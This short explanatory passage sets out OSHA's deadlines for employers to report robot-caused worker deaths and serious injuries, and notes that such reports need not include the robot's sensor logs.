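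When a robot kills or seriously injures a worker, the employer must report it to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), within eight hours for a death and within 24 hours for a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. The employer must briefly describe what happened but does not have to supply the robot's sensor logs, which the manufacturer may hold. The report can therefore show that a robot injured someone without showing whether the robot had detected them.
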